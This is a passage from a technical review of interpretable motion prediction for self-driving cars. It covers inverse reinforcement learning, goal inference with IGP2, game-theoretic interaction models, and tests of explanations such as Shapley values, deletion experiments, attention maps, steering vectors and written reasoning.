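Real road networks have far too many paths to list. The software instead works backwards from the goal, with

Q(s, a) = R(s) + V(s′)

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

where action a leads from position s to position s′. The probability of choosing a is exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). This calculation never lists whole paths, but it must visit every position, so finer grids take longer.

### From taxi routes to pedestrians

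Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using more than 100,000 miles of GPS data and a map of over 300,000 road segments. They described each route with 22 features, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. Given the start and destination, the method predicted a most likely route that shared an average of 79% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72% for the fastest route. The overlap was at least 90% on 53% of trips, compared with 43% of trips for the fastest route.

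The learned weights are easy to read because the researchers converted them to seconds. Each road segment, for example, carries a fixed cost of 1.4 seconds, which discourages routes made up of many short streets.

The same model can infer an unknown destination. After a driver has travelled from A to B, the probability of a destination g is proportional to

P(g) · Σ exp(reward of paths from B to g) / Σ exp(reward of paths from A to g)

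When a taxi heads west, it moves away from the eastern destinations, so the ratio for them falls. These forecasts cover whole trips, but a self-driving car needs predicted positions for the next few seconds.

In *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians* (2009), Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues built a model that learns the cost of walking past different features of the surroundings, so that a robot could plan around people. Because the costs are tied to features rather than fixed places, the model still works when the furniture is moved or the robot enters a new building. In 2012, Kris Kitani and colleagues applied the approach to pedestrians in surveillance video, with costs for surfaces such as pavement and grass.

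### Reading a driver's weights

In *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Wu and Lv (2020) applied the method to cars on a Los Angeles highway. They generated about 30 candidate paths for each car by combining up to three lanes with eleven target speeds. They learned seven weights from the data, for speed, three measures of discomfort, closeness to the cars in front and behind, and how much other drivers would have to brake. They fixed an eighth weight, for collisions, at −10.

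A smaller, invented version shows how to read such a model. The features are scaled from 0 to 1:

| | Weight | Keep lane | Move left | Move right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Discomfort | −1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Closeness to car ahead | −4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Braking by others | −3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Reward | | −1.1 | −0.9 | 0.6 |
| Probability | | 13% | 16% | 71% |

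An engineer could put this into words as "The driver will probably move right, because staying means following too closely and moving left would make someone brake." The explanation is also easy to test. If the car in the left lane weren't there and the braking feature fell to 0.1, moving left and moving right would each have a probability of 46%. Huang and colleagues explain one real overtaking manoeuvre in the same way, and their model gave the driver's actual lane change a probability of nearly 75%.

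Interpreting the weights can still mislead. If sharp steering and braking by others almost always occur together in the recordings, the data determine only their combined effect, and the split between the two weights is nearly arbitrary. The forecast would be just as good, but the explanation for it could be wrong. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that many sets of weights can produce the same average features.

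Huang and colleagues measured accuracy by the distance from the true position after five seconds, averaged over 100 vehicles:

| Model | Forecasts allowed | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Weights fitted to each driver | best of 3 | 2.07 m |
| Weights shared by all drivers | best of 3 | 2.68 m |
| Intelligent Driver Model plus a lane-change rule | 1 | 4.50 m |
| Constant velocity | 1 | 4.99 m |

The comparison favours the learned weights because they are allowed three predictions. The result for individual drivers is also less impressive than it looks, because the training and test data overlap. Each recording lasted 50 to 70 seconds, and the researchers cut it into 50 five-second segments, so neighbouring segments must overlap. They chose 35 at random for training and tested on the other 15, so most test segments share several seconds with training segments. In practice, a self-driving car would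 also rarely have a minute of data on an unfamiliar driver.

The shared weights are therefore the better guide. Their error was 2.68 m when the model used the recorded movements of surrounding cars, and rose only to 2.72 m when it had to forecast them. Removing the feature for braking by others raised the error with recorded movements to 3.41 m. A few readable terms can evidently capture some useful interaction, at least on a highway. But the comparison didn't include a neural network, and scoring one set of candidates took about 30 seconds on a desktop processor without parallel computing.

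Some designers keep the cost function interpretable even when other parts of the system are not. *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022) uses a linear cost function "to maintain interpretability" when evaluating possible manoeuvres and the predicted reactions of other road users.

### Inferring a goal with IGP2

A model can also start with known costs and infer the goal. *Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Albrecht, Brewitt and colleagues, 2020) describes IGP2, which does this for every car near the self-driving car. IGP2 first lists possible goals, such as the exits of a junction. For each goal, it then computes the best plan from the car's first observed position, and a second plan that follows the car's actual movement so far and continues in the best way from there. The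 reward depends on driving time, jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes), the curvature of the path and the distance to the car ahead.

If the car is really heading for a goal, its movement so far should have cost it little. IGP2 therefore sets the likelihood of the observed movement s, given goal G, to

L(s | G) = exp(β(r̄ − r̂))

where r̂ is the reward of the best plan, r̄ is the reward of the plan that includes the actual movement, and β states how strictly drivers optimise. Albrecht and colleagues set β to 1. Multiplying each likelihood by the goal's prior probability and rescaling gives the probability of each goal.

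Suppose a car on a roundabout moves to the outer lane and slows down. This costs 0.2 more than the best plan for the next exit, and 2.0 more than the best plan for going straight on. If the two goals were equally likely beforehand, the probability of the exit is

e^(−0.2) / (e^(−0.2) + e^(−2.0)) = 0.819 / (0.819 + 0.135) = 0.86

The car will probably leave, because its movement would have wasted time if it were going straight on. This explanation follows directly from the calculation. *A Human-Centric Method for Generating Causal Explanations in Natural Language* (2022) builds on IGP2 to produce such explanations automatically.

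The 0.86 also depends on the assumed values of β and the prior probability of each goal. With β = 0.5 the probability would be 0.71, and with β = 2 it would be 0.97. If nine cars in ten go straight on at this roundabout, the probability of the exit falls to 0.40 for the same observed movement. An engineer can see both assumptions and vary them.

To plan its own path, IGP2 uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible sequences of actions and favours those that have worked well. Each simulation draws a goal and a path for every other car according to their probabilities. Albrecht and colleagues tested the system in four simulated scenarios, with 100 variations of each. They compared it with the same planner using constant-velocity forecasts, and with a cautious version that always waited for traffic on priority lanes to pass. The table gives the average driving time:

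| Scenario | IGP2 | Constant velocity | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead changes lanes to exit | 6.0 s | 6.0 s | 6.0 s |
| Car waits to turn across traffic | 7.2 s | 9.8 s | 12.9 s |
| Car prepares to leave a roundabout | 8.5 s | 10.5 s | 10.9 s |
| Car leaves a gap for merging | 10.8 s | 12.8 s | 16.8 s |

In the second scenario, an approaching car slows down and stops at a junction. Stopping makes sense only if the car is going to turn across the oncoming traffic, so IGP2 predicts that it will wait for another car to pass, and uses that time to enter the road. The constant-velocity planner waits until the approaching car has almost stopped. In two simulated towns, IGP2 and the cautious version both completed all 20 routes, but the cautious version took considerably longer.

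These results support the idea that goals help a car to drive less timidly. They are weaker evidence about real drivers, because the simulated cars chose from the same list of manoeuvres that IGP2 uses to interpret them. The researchers also simulated the step that detects another car's current manoeuvre, giving the correct one a probability of 0.9.

### When drivers respond to each other

When IGP2 infers a car's goal, it simplifies interaction by assuming that other cars will keep a constant speed and by not checking the inferred plan for collisions. Game theory represents interaction more fully by making each driver's best choice depend on what the others choose.

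Suppose car A wants to merge in front of car B. The invented costs below give A's cost first and B's second:

| | B keeps its speed | B slows down |
|---|---|---|
| A merges | 20, 20 | 1, 2 |
| A waits | 4, 0 | 5, 3 |

In a leader-follower game, one driver commits first and the other responds. If B leads, it keeps its speed at no cost, because A will then wait. If A leads, it merges, because B will then slow down to avoid a cost of 20. The same costs therefore give opposite predictions depending on who leads, which the modeller has to decide, perhaps from right of way or from who arrives first.

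Level-k reasoning limits how far each driver thinks ahead. A level-0 driver ignores the other car and carries on. A level-1 driver responds as if the other driver is at level 0, and a level-2 driver responds as if the other is at level 1. In the example, a level-1 A expects B to keep its speed and waits, while a level-1 B expects A to merge and slows down, so two level-1 drivers both give way. If both are at level 2, A merges, B keeps its speed, and they collide. The model can therefore represent misunderstandings, but only if it has a good estimate of each driver's level.

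A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) includes this missing knowledge in the planning problem. The car can't directly observe whether B is willing to give way, so it keeps a probability that B is willing and updates it after each observation, as a hidden Markov model does. The planner can also take future observations into account, for example by having the car edge forward slightly to see how B reacts.

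In both approaches, as in joint prediction, the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of road users. Eight road users with five options each have 390,625 combinations of choices, and about 150 billion sequences if they all choose again a second later. In a POMDP, eight drivers who may or may not be willing to give way have 2⁸ = 256 combinations of hidden attitudes. If each driver can react in two ways, the planner's five actions lead to 1,280 possible results after one step and about 1.6 million after two.

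Approximations reduce computation by leaving out part of the problem. Level-k reasoning needs only 80 evaluations for one choice by eight road users at two levels, because it fixes what each driver believes about the others. IGP2 runs just 30 simulations each time it plans, in which the other cars follow the paths drawn for them and adjust only their distance to the car ahead. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that predicting all the interacting vehicles with their method would greatly increase computing time, though parallel processing would help.

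In *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions*, Remy, Chang and Leung (2026) object to modelling interaction through goals and costs because other drivers' objectives are unknown, and inferring them for several interacting people is still an open problem. They also argue that a single objective mixes safety, effort and preference, which makes a weight on other people's welfare hard to interpret.

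They instead model how far each driver will depart from their intended movement to keep everyone safe. If cars A and B must brake by a combined 3 m/s², and the penalty for departing from its plan is twice as high for A as for B, A brakes at 1 m/s² and B at 2 m/s². Each pair of road users needs only one safety condition, so 20 road users need 190. However, a neural network sets the shares of responsibility, so an engineer can see that B is expected to do most of the braking but can't trace why.

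### When drivers are not rational

The rationality assumption can fail even with one driver and a simple cost function. Suppose a driver looking at a phone drifts towards the next lane. The drift costs 1.5 more than the best plan for staying in lane and 0.3 more than the best plan for changing lanes. With equal priors, the model assigns the lane change a probability of 77%, although the driver doesn't intend to change lanes.

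That error might only make the self-driving car more cautious. The opposite error is more dangerous. An inattentive driver may fail to brake for a red light or a queue, and a model built on the assumption that drivers avoid collisions will give this a probability near zero. A collision penalty of 10, like the one Huang and colleagues used, can make a path about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times less likely than an otherwise equal path without a collision. Lowering the penalty would improve forecasts for distracted drivers but worsen them for attentive ones.

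A driver can also seem irrational because the observer lacks information. *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility* (2021) assumes that drivers always act optimally but that an observer can't see all their rewards. For example, a driver may brake for a pothole that the self-driving car hasn't detected. The paper shows that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning is a special case of this view. The same probabilities can therefore describe a careless driver or a sensible driver with hidden reasons, though better sensors would improve the forecast only in the second case.

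Considering several possible goals and paths gives some protection when another driver behaves irrationally. Albrecht and colleagues changed the roundabout and merging scenarios so that the other car slowed down as if to exit or stop, then suddenly accelerated straight on. A version of IGP2 that considered only the most likely goal and path collided in 2 to 3% of these cases, while the full version had no collisions. In some of the ordinary scenarios, the full version drove slightly more slowly because it allowed for less likely goals. The test covers only one kind of irrational behaviour, so it doesn't show how IGP2 would handle a driver who isn't watching the road.

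The model fails differently when the true goal is missing from its list. Suppose the list contains only the two exits of a junction, and a delivery van stops in the middle of the road. The van's behaviour has a cost 3 higher than the best plan for one exit and 5 higher than the best plan for the other. Because the probabilities must sum to one, the model gives the first exit 88%, although neither goal fits. IGP2 reduces this problem by adding a stopping goal when a car comes to rest in dense traffic, but a person had to anticipate the need for that rule.

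An engineer can at least detect this error. The likelihoods of the two exits before rescaling are only 0.05 and 0.007, so a simple threshold could warn that the list contains no good explanation. The neural networks that lead the benchmarks give no such obvious warning on an unfamiliar road layout.

### Accuracy on the same data

*GRIT* (Brewitt, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2021) compared IGP2's goal inference with neural networks on recordings of real traffic at three German junctions and a roundabout. The task was to identify which exit each vehicle would take. A recurrent network was the most accurate overall. IGP2 was less accurate than that network but did better than a deep network that generated possible trajectories and counted how many ended near each exit. The paper's own method, which uses small decision trees, came close to the recurrent network in accuracy.

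Part of IGP2's error came from failing to find a plan to the exit that the driver actually took, so it gave that exit zero probability. This happened in about 1% of samples at the roundabout and at one junction, and in 7% and 10% at the other two. IGP2 was also the only method too slow to run in real time. *Verifiable Goal Recognition for Autonomous Driving with Occlusions* (2022) describes both slowness and the difficulty of proving anything about the output as typical of inverse planning.

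The comparison gave the recurrent network an advantage, because the researchers trained a separate network for each junction and tested it at the same junction. IGP2 took little from the recordings of those junctions besides the prior probabilities of the exits. A test at unfamiliar junctions would show whether planning transfers better to new places, as its supporters claim. Even so, IGP2 did not match the network, and this is the most direct evidence available on whether an interpretable planning model can do so on real traffic.

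Other researchers have tried to make planning-based prediction more accurate by computing the reward with a neural network. *GoIRL* (Pei, Shi and colleagues, 2025) divides the surroundings into a grid of 25 by 25 cells, and a network assigns each cell a reward based on the map and the movements of nearby road users. The maximum-entropy calculation turns these rewards into probabilities for moving from cell to cell. The software then samples 600 plans, converts them into smooth trajectories, groups these into six and adjusts each one. *Foresight in Motion* describes a similar model, FiM, from the same group.

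Both perform about as well as good pattern-based networks. The table gives results on the first Argoverse dataset, with a horizon of three seconds:

| Model | Class | Final error, best of six | Brier-minFDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaneGCN | pattern-based | 1.36 m | 2.06 m |
| DSP | pattern-based | 1.22 m | 1.86 m |
| FiM | planning-based, network reward | 1.20 m | 1.83 m |
| HiVT | pattern-based | 1.17 m | 1.84 m |
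| GoIRL | planning-based, network reward | 1.17 m | 1.80 m |
| FutureNet-LOF | pattern-based | 1.03 m | 1.66 m |

The figures for FutureNet-LOF come from *Fine-Grained Behavior and Lane Constraints Guided Trajectory Prediction Method* (2025), and the rest come from the two studies by Pei and colleagues. On the nuScenes dataset, GoIRL and FiM had average errors of 0.86 m and 0.88 m with five forecasts, lower than the other methods in their comparisons. P2T, an older planning-based method that took the map as an image, had an error of 1.45 m. Much of the recent improvement may therefore come from better networks for processing the map and traffic, and pattern-based models use such networks too.

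Pei and colleagues also retrained two leading pattern-based networks, QCNet and DeMo, to forecast three seconds ahead on Argoverse 2. With six forecasts, FiM's final error was 0.53 m, compared with 0.54 m for DeMo and 0.55 m for QCNet. Removing the reward calculation from FiM raised its error on the first Argoverse dataset from 1.01 m to 2.19 m, but the reduced model was a weak baseline, much less accurate than the LaneGCN network from 2020. A fairer comparison is with a version that replaced the reward calculation with an ordinary attention block, which had an error of 1.49 m.

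Some evidence suggests that learned rewards help when a road changes. When Pei and colleagues edited a recorded scene to make part of the road undrivable, GoIRL's forecasts moved to the remaining route, while DSP's did not adapt properly. A planner should adapt in the way GoIRL did, because it searches for a new path when the old one becomes unattractive. However, the evidence comes from individual scenes, and GoIRL forecasts only one road user at a time.

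Pei and colleagues call the learned reward interpretable, and an engineer can display the 625 cell rewards to see where the model predicts a car will go. But the engineer can't see why the deep network assigned those rewards. The final trajectory can also depart from the plan, because later parts of the network receive other information about the scene. Huang and colleagues kept their reward linear because they expected a neural network to make it harder to interpret and perhaps less able to generalise.

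The evidence from planning-based models therefore supports a weaker form of the premise that large models must learn the dependencies in a scene. IGP2 shows that an interpretable model can use the map, the goals and some interaction, and Huang and colleagues got useful highway forecasts from only seven learned, shared weights. Neither study shows that such a model can match a large network's displacement errors in difficult city traffic. GoIRL comes close to the leading networks, but it has 3.6 million weights.

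## Explaining a trained predictor

An engineer can also try to explain a trained network's forecasts without changing the network. If such explanations are accurate, the premise that nobody can inspect a large learned model the way they can inspect equations is too strong. Checking an explanation is difficult because it may sound right to an engineer but not describe what the network computed. The most direct check is to change something that is important according to the explanation and see whether the forecast changes.

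### Measuring each road user's contribution

Suppose a network predicts that a car will stop because two pedestrians are blocking its path. Deleting one of them leaves the forecast unchanged, since the other still blocks the road, so testing them one at a time would suggest that neither matters. Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this mistake by averaging a road user's contribution over every combination of the others. For road user i among n,

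φᵢ = Σ_S [E(S) − E(S ∪ {i})] / (n · C(n−1, |S|))

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i, E(S) is the forecast error when the network receives only the road users in S, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. If the error is 4 m with neither pedestrian and 1 m with either or both, each pedestrian's value is ½ · 3 + ½ · 0 = 1.5 m.

Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *You Mostly Walk Alone*, applied this method to Trajectron++, PECNet and other networks designed to model interaction. They removed a neighbour by cutting its connection to the predicted road user, and measured the contribution of the road user's own past by comparing it with a history of standing still. For each forecast, they recorded the contribution of the most influential neighbour, then averaged these contributions over the dataset.

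That average was close to zero on ETH/UCY, on nuScenes and on the Stanford Drone Dataset, which shows pedestrians, cyclists and cars from above. A random road user copied in from another time or place scored about the same as a real neighbour. Removing all the neighbours raised the final error of Trajectron++, and of the researchers' stronger version of it, by at most about 2%. Schöller and colleagues had earlier found that neighbours' positions did not improve pedestrian forecasts, and these results extend that finding to networks designed to model interaction.

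On recordings of professional basketball, the same designs relied heavily on information about the other players. Without it, the final error rose by 69% for Trajectron++ and more than doubled for the stronger version. The networks can evidently learn interactions when the data contain enough of them, so an engineer might first collect different recordings before redesigning the network.

Makansi and colleagues warn that a value near zero doesn't prove that neighbours have no influence on people, because the network may have failed to learn that influence. The result also depends on the recordings. Information about other road users clearly reduced the prediction error for vehicles in Ettinger and colleagues' deliberately difficult scenes.

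### Deleting irrelevant cars

Average errors can also hide changes in individual forecasts, because a neighbour may improve one forecast and worsen another, and the two effects cancel out. *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) examined the individual changes. Five people watched each scene from the Waymo validation data and marked every road user that affected how the recording car drove. The researchers treated a road user as relevant if at least one person marked it. On average, only 13% of road users were relevant, and cyclists were more likely to be relevant than vehicles or pedestrians.

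The researchers then deleted all the irrelevant road users and asked three networks to forecast the recording car's path again. The errors are minADE with six trajectories, averaged over horizons of three, five and eight seconds:

| Network | Full scene | After deletion | Average change per scene, up or down |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 m | 0.395 m | 0.141 m (38%) |
| Scene Transformer | 0.250 m | 0.265 m | 0.067 m (27%) |
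| Wayformer | 0.393 m | 0.406 m | 0.101 m (26%) |

The average error rose by only 3 to 6%, but individual errors changed by about a quarter to more than a third of the original average. MultiPath++ became more accurate in 43% of scenes. Most changes were below 0.1 m, but a few exceeded 1 m and some reached 8 m. In one scene, Scene Transformer no longer predicted the right turn the car made.

The networks did respond more strongly to relevant road users. Deleting them changed the error by 0.145 m on average, compared with 0.051 m for deleting an equal number of irrelevant ones. A version of Scene Transformer that forecast all road users jointly was more sensitive to irrelevant deletions than one that forecast them separately. Roelofs and colleagues suspect that joint modelling makes a network depend more on irrelevant road users. If so, taking in more of the scene makes a network less robust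 as well as harder to interpret.

A forecast could change for several reasons when an irrelevant car is removed from the scene. The network may have learned a coincidence, such as a link between full car parks and right turns. It may use parked cars to work out where the road runs, although the map already contains this information. Roelofs and colleagues found examples in which the forecasts broke the rules of the road layout once the cars were gone. Or the edited scene may be emptier than anything in the training data, in which case the test is weak evidence about normal driving. Consistent with this, the networks were more sensitive when more road users were removed.

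A shift is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't in itself prove a fault. The labellers judged what influenced the driver, but a predictor can reasonably use clues that didn't influence the driver. If a car in the next lane brakes for an obstacle that the sensors can't see, its braking is evidence that the predicted car will brake too. The labellers were also told to ignore chains of influence, so in a queue of five cars they would mark only the last one, even if the first was about to brake.

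Training can reduce this sensitivity. Randomly leaving out stationary road users during training lowered the average change for one version of MultiPath++ from 0.226 m to 0.183 m and also made it more accurate on the original scenes. *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (2023) trains networks on simulated scenes, where the designer knows who influences whom, before moving them to real data.

Deleting a car from a scene gives reliable information about the network's behaviour because the engineer runs the actual network on the edited scene. It doesn't reveal how the network produces its prediction, and it covers only the scenes that somebody tests. But with an equation such as the Intelligent Driver Model, an engineer can work out the effect of removing a car in every scene at once.

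### Attention maps

Attention weights appear to explain a prediction without extra experiments, because the network already computes them. Carrasco Limeros, Majchrowska and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Explainable Motion Prediction using Heterogeneous Graph Representations*, built a predictor called XHGP around this idea. It represents the scene as a graph whose nodes are lanes, vehicles and pedestrians. One set of attention weights ranks individual neighbours, and another ranks types of relation, such as pedestrian to vehicle. An engineer can draw the weights as lines of varying thickness between road users. The design did not reduce accuracy on nuScenes, where XHGP had a minADE of 1.27 m with five trajectories, compared with 1.28 m for the model it was based on.

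A large attention weight does not necessarily mean a large influence on the prediction. Attention multiplies each weight by a vector of information, so a parked van with a weight of 60% and a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.06, while a cyclist with a weight of 10% and a vector of length 2 contributes 0.2. Later layers can also cancel the contribution. In 2019, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace showed that, in networks that classify text, very different attention weights could often give the same output. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied that an explanation can be useful without being the only possible one, and that weights invented for a single example are not weights that a trained network would produce. By their argument, attention weights can still be evidence of what influenced a prediction, but this needs to be tested on the network in question.

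Carrasco Limeros and colleagues did test it. They compared attention with GNNExplainer, a separate method that searches for the smallest part of a graph that preserves the forecast. It gives each connection a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights to keep the forecast close to the original while using as few connections as possible. Both methods highlighted similar road users. The researchers then deleted the elements marked as important, and separately deleted everything else:

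| | GNNExplainer | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Share of elements not marked as important | 81% | 64% |
| Forecast changed after deleting the important elements (higher is better) | 47% | 57% |
| Forecast changed after keeping only the important elements (lower is better) | 97% | 96% |

The last row is a poor result for both methods. If the highlighted elements accounted for the forecast, the network should usually make the same forecast from them alone, but it almost never did. Deleting them made no difference in about half the cases. The percentages depend on how similar two trajectories must be to count as the same, and a scene stripped of most of its elements is an unusual input. Even so, the agreement between the two methods is weak evidence that either is right.

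Attention maps can also exaggerate the influence of neighbouring road users. The weights on a set of neighbours always add up to 100%, so one of them will stand out even if all the neighbours together hardly matter. When the researchers hid all other road users from XHGP, its error rose only from 1.27 m to 1.38 m, whereas hiding the lanes raised it to 2.72 m. Thick lines on a map between a car and nearby pedestrians could therefore make XHGP seem to rely on them more than it does.

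The maps did lead to one plausible discovery. XHGP gave high weights to pedestrians and vehicles that stood at the edge of the road and took no part in the manoeuvre. The researchers suggest that it used them to locate the edge, because its map contained only the centre lines of lanes. This is consistent with what Roelofs and colleagues suspected about parked cars. An engineer could test this explanation by adding road edges to the map and checking whether the weights fall.

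The researchers got clearer answers by editing scenes. In one, they moved a bicycle into the path of the predicted car and removed the vehicle in front. The car slowed sharply in eight of the ten predicted trajectories and turned right in the other two. In another, they placed a stationary vehicle ahead of the car. It then turned right instead of going straight in most trajectories, although it left the road in two unlikely ones. XHGP can evidently respond to other road users in some scenes, even though they make little difference to its average error. But the researchers picked these scenes by hand, so the results don't show how often it responds sensibly.

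### Probing and steering hidden states

Other researchers look for readable information inside the network. A particular combination of the numbers in a hidden state may stand for something simple, such as speed, even if no single number does. A linear probe tests this by taking the hidden state h, computing Wh + b, and picking the class, such as "low speed", with the highest score. Researchers train W and b but leave the network unchanged. If the probe is accurate on new examples, the hidden state contains the information in an easily accessible form.

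In *Words in Motion*, Taş and Wagner (2024) attached probes to three motion transformers to classify speed, acceleration, direction and type of road user. Accuracy was generally high, and on the Waymo data a probe on the RedMotion network identified the speed class in 95% of cases. The probes classify the road user's past motion, which is already in the input, so this accuracy is less surprising than it sounds. Probes also can't show that the network uses the information they find.

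To test whether the network uses it, Taş and Wagner changed the hidden states. They subtracted the hidden states of slow road users from those of fast ones and extracted the main direction of difference, v. They then added a multiple of this control vector before the network made its forecast:

h′ = h + τv

With a suitably scaled vector, τ = −50 reduced the predicted speed by roughly 50%. For changes between −50% and +50%, a straight line explained 98% of the variation in speed. The changed forecasts still fitted the road, and in one example, raising the speed before a predicted right turn changed the predicted route. This is stronger evidence than an attention map because the researchers altered the supposed cause and saw the expected effect.

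The names given to the directions are less reliable. The acceleration vector and the pedestrian-to-vehicle vector were only 7 degrees apart, so adding one is almost the same as adding the other. Taş and Wagner expected some similarity, since vehicles are faster than pedestrians. But an engineer who added the second vector to test how the predictor would treat a pedestrian as a vehicle would mostly be testing the effect of higher speed.

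Steering also worked less well on Argoverse 2. When the researchers trained RedMotion on that dataset with the same lengths of history and forecast, the probe's accuracy fell to 75%, and a straight line explained 28% of the variation in speed, compared with 97% for the equivalent vector on Waymo.

They also suggested a practical use. When they halved the future speeds in the Waymo validation data, RedMotion's minADE rose to 3.27 m, and correcting the forecasts with τ = −50 reduced it to 1.17 m. The researchers knew the size of the change because they had created it, but a car in an unfamiliar city would first have to estimate how differently people drive there.

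Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate features that share the same numbers. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026), which applies them to end-to-end driving models, explains that one artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, because a network can learn more features than it has neurons. The autoencoder approximates a hidden state x as

x ≈ Dz

where D is a learned dictionary with more columns than x has entries, and z is a list of weights that are mostly zero. Each column ideally represents one concept, so an engineer would need to examine only the few that are active in a given scene.

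Sparse autoencoders added little in the motion transformers. Taş and Wagner used one to refine their speed vector, which raised the variation explained by a straight line only from 97% to 98%. The vectors for acceleration and type of road user stayed 7 degrees apart. The best version had 128 dimensions, the same as the hidden state, so it had no extra dimensions to represent more features.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) argues that most interpretable driving models only add readable outputs, such as captions or predicted movements, without identifying the internal features that the planner uses. It examines whether the features found by sparse autoencoders match motion and visual cues, and whether changing them changes the driving. Both questions matter because a feature that seems to match a cue can still have no effect on the driving.

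So far, this work explains how a network represents the movement of one road user better than how it represents what is likely to happen in the scene. An engineer can find and change "speed" in RedMotion, which weakens the claim that nobody can inspect a large network at all. Finding "will give way because the cyclist has priority" would be far more useful to a safety assessor, but *Words in Motion* did not probe for anything of that kind.

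### Intentions that people can read

A simpler approach is to make the output easier to read. *Towards trustworthy multi-modal motion prediction* (Carrasco Limeros, Majchrowska and colleagues, 2023) adds an intention layer to DenseTNT, a network that predicts 12 possible end points. The layer assigns each end point to nearby lanes, discards lanes that point more than 45 degrees away from the car's heading, and groups end points on the same route. An engineer then sees a few options, such as keeping the lane or changing lanes, each with a probability and an area that shows the uncertainty about speed.

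The layer works only on the output, so it doesn't explain how DenseTNT chose the end points. About 7% of DenseTNT's predictions led into oncoming traffic, and the layer discarded them all. This improved the forecasts, but an engineer who sees only the filtered forecasts won't learn that the network makes this mistake. The layer would also discard a correct forecast of a driver who overtakes on the wrong side of the road.

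The researchers also proposed a wider evaluation that would expose such faults, covering accuracy, diversity (whether the trajectories represent different options) and admissibility (whether they stay on the road, avoid collisions and follow traffic rules). For admissibility, they introduced a measure of the share of trajectories that head into oncoming traffic. They recommend considering all three because a single score can be misleading. One common measure of diversity, for instance, divides the average final error by the smallest, so adding absurd trajectories can raise a model's score.

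Their robustness test simulated perception failures. Hiding 30% of the lanes raised DenseTNT's minADE on the first Argoverse dataset from 0.76 m to 0.95 m, while hiding all other road users raised it only to 0.80 m. XHGP showed the same pattern on nuScenes. The researchers attribute this pattern partly to the benchmarks, which contain too few scenes where another road user determines what happens.

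To find out whether the intention layer made forecasts more interpretable, they surveyed 39 technical experts for about twenty minutes each. The participants saw pairs of displays, chose the one they found more interpretable, rated both on a five-point scale and explained their choice. The table gives the mean ratings:

| Comparison | First display | Second display | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
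| One trajectory or several (nuScenes) | 3.4 | 4.2 | yes |
| One trajectory or several without probabilities (Argoverse) | 3.3 | 3.6 | no |
| Three trajectories or ten | 3.8 | 3.6 | no |
| Horizon of six seconds or two | 4.3 | 2.9 | yes |
| Trajectories or intentions | 3.2 | 4.1 | yes |

In the last comparison, 87% of participants found the intentions easier to understand. Many said that people think about other drivers in terms of manoeuvres rather than exact paths. Showing several trajectories was clearly better than showing one only when the display included their probabilities.

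The survey measured participants' preferences and their feeling of understanding, but did not test whether they could use a display to answer a question correctly. Their preference for six seconds over two, for example, is not evidence of better understanding, since a longer line on the screen reveals nothing more about how the network works. Some participants said that ten trajectories were hard to interpret but made the system seem more reliable, so a display can raise trust without raising understanding. A test of understanding would check whether people who had seen an explanation could predict the network's forecasts for edited scenes better than people who had not.

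### Explanations in words

*Trajectory Prediction Meets Large Language Models* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes several predictors that use language models to generate explanations in full sentences. LC-LLM forecasts lane changes and outputs a reason for them, for example that a vehicle is merging left because the one ahead is slow. CoT-Drive writes out intermediate steps before it forecasts, for example that a car is approaching a stop sign and should slow down. The survey describes these explanations as promising but lists whether they match how the model made its forecast as an unsolved problem.

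*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of driving models that write out their reasoning, explains how the written reasoning can fail to influence the trajectory. Some models generate both from the same visual features, without making the trajectory depend on the text. The text can then be sensible and match the trajectory, yet play no part in producing it. Long written reasoning is also too slow for real-time driving, so developers train faster models that keep much of its benefit but may not preserve the link between reasons and actions.

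*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) tested whether a driving model's written reasoning causes its plan. The study built a large set of driving questions with written reasoning from recorded drives, trained driving models on it, and then removed parts of the input. Removing the reasoning hardly changed planning scores, but they fell sharply when the models lost the information about the car's own state and its route. The study proposes that the written reasoning is a by-product of training and doesn't cause the plan.

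*CausalDriveBench* (2026) replaced the models' reasoning with contradictory instructions that called for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration in the same scene. The trajectories stayed nearly identical as long as the models had either camera images or the car's own history. The instructions had no measurable influence on AlpaMayo-1.5 in any condition, and they influenced OpenREAD a little, but only without the images.

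These are strong results, because a model that acted on its written reasons should brake when the text calls for emergency braking. A good driving model ought to ignore text that contradicts the scene, which might explain why the models resisted false reasons, but not why removing the true ones made so little difference. The tests concern models that choose the car's own path, so they are only indirect evidence about predictors such as LC-LLM. Still, anybody who wants to use such a predictor's explanations as safety evidence should first run the same tests on it.

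A stated reason can also be correct even if the text has no effect on the trajectory. Suppose a model writes "slowing for the cyclist", but its visual features alone make it slow down for the cyclist. Deleting the text would not change the trajectory, but the explanation would still be true. Checking it requires removing the cyclist from the input. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) uses both kinds of test. It changes the meaning of the reasoning to see whether the trajectory changes to match, and it removes an object mentioned in the reasoning to see how this affects the new reasoning and trajectory.

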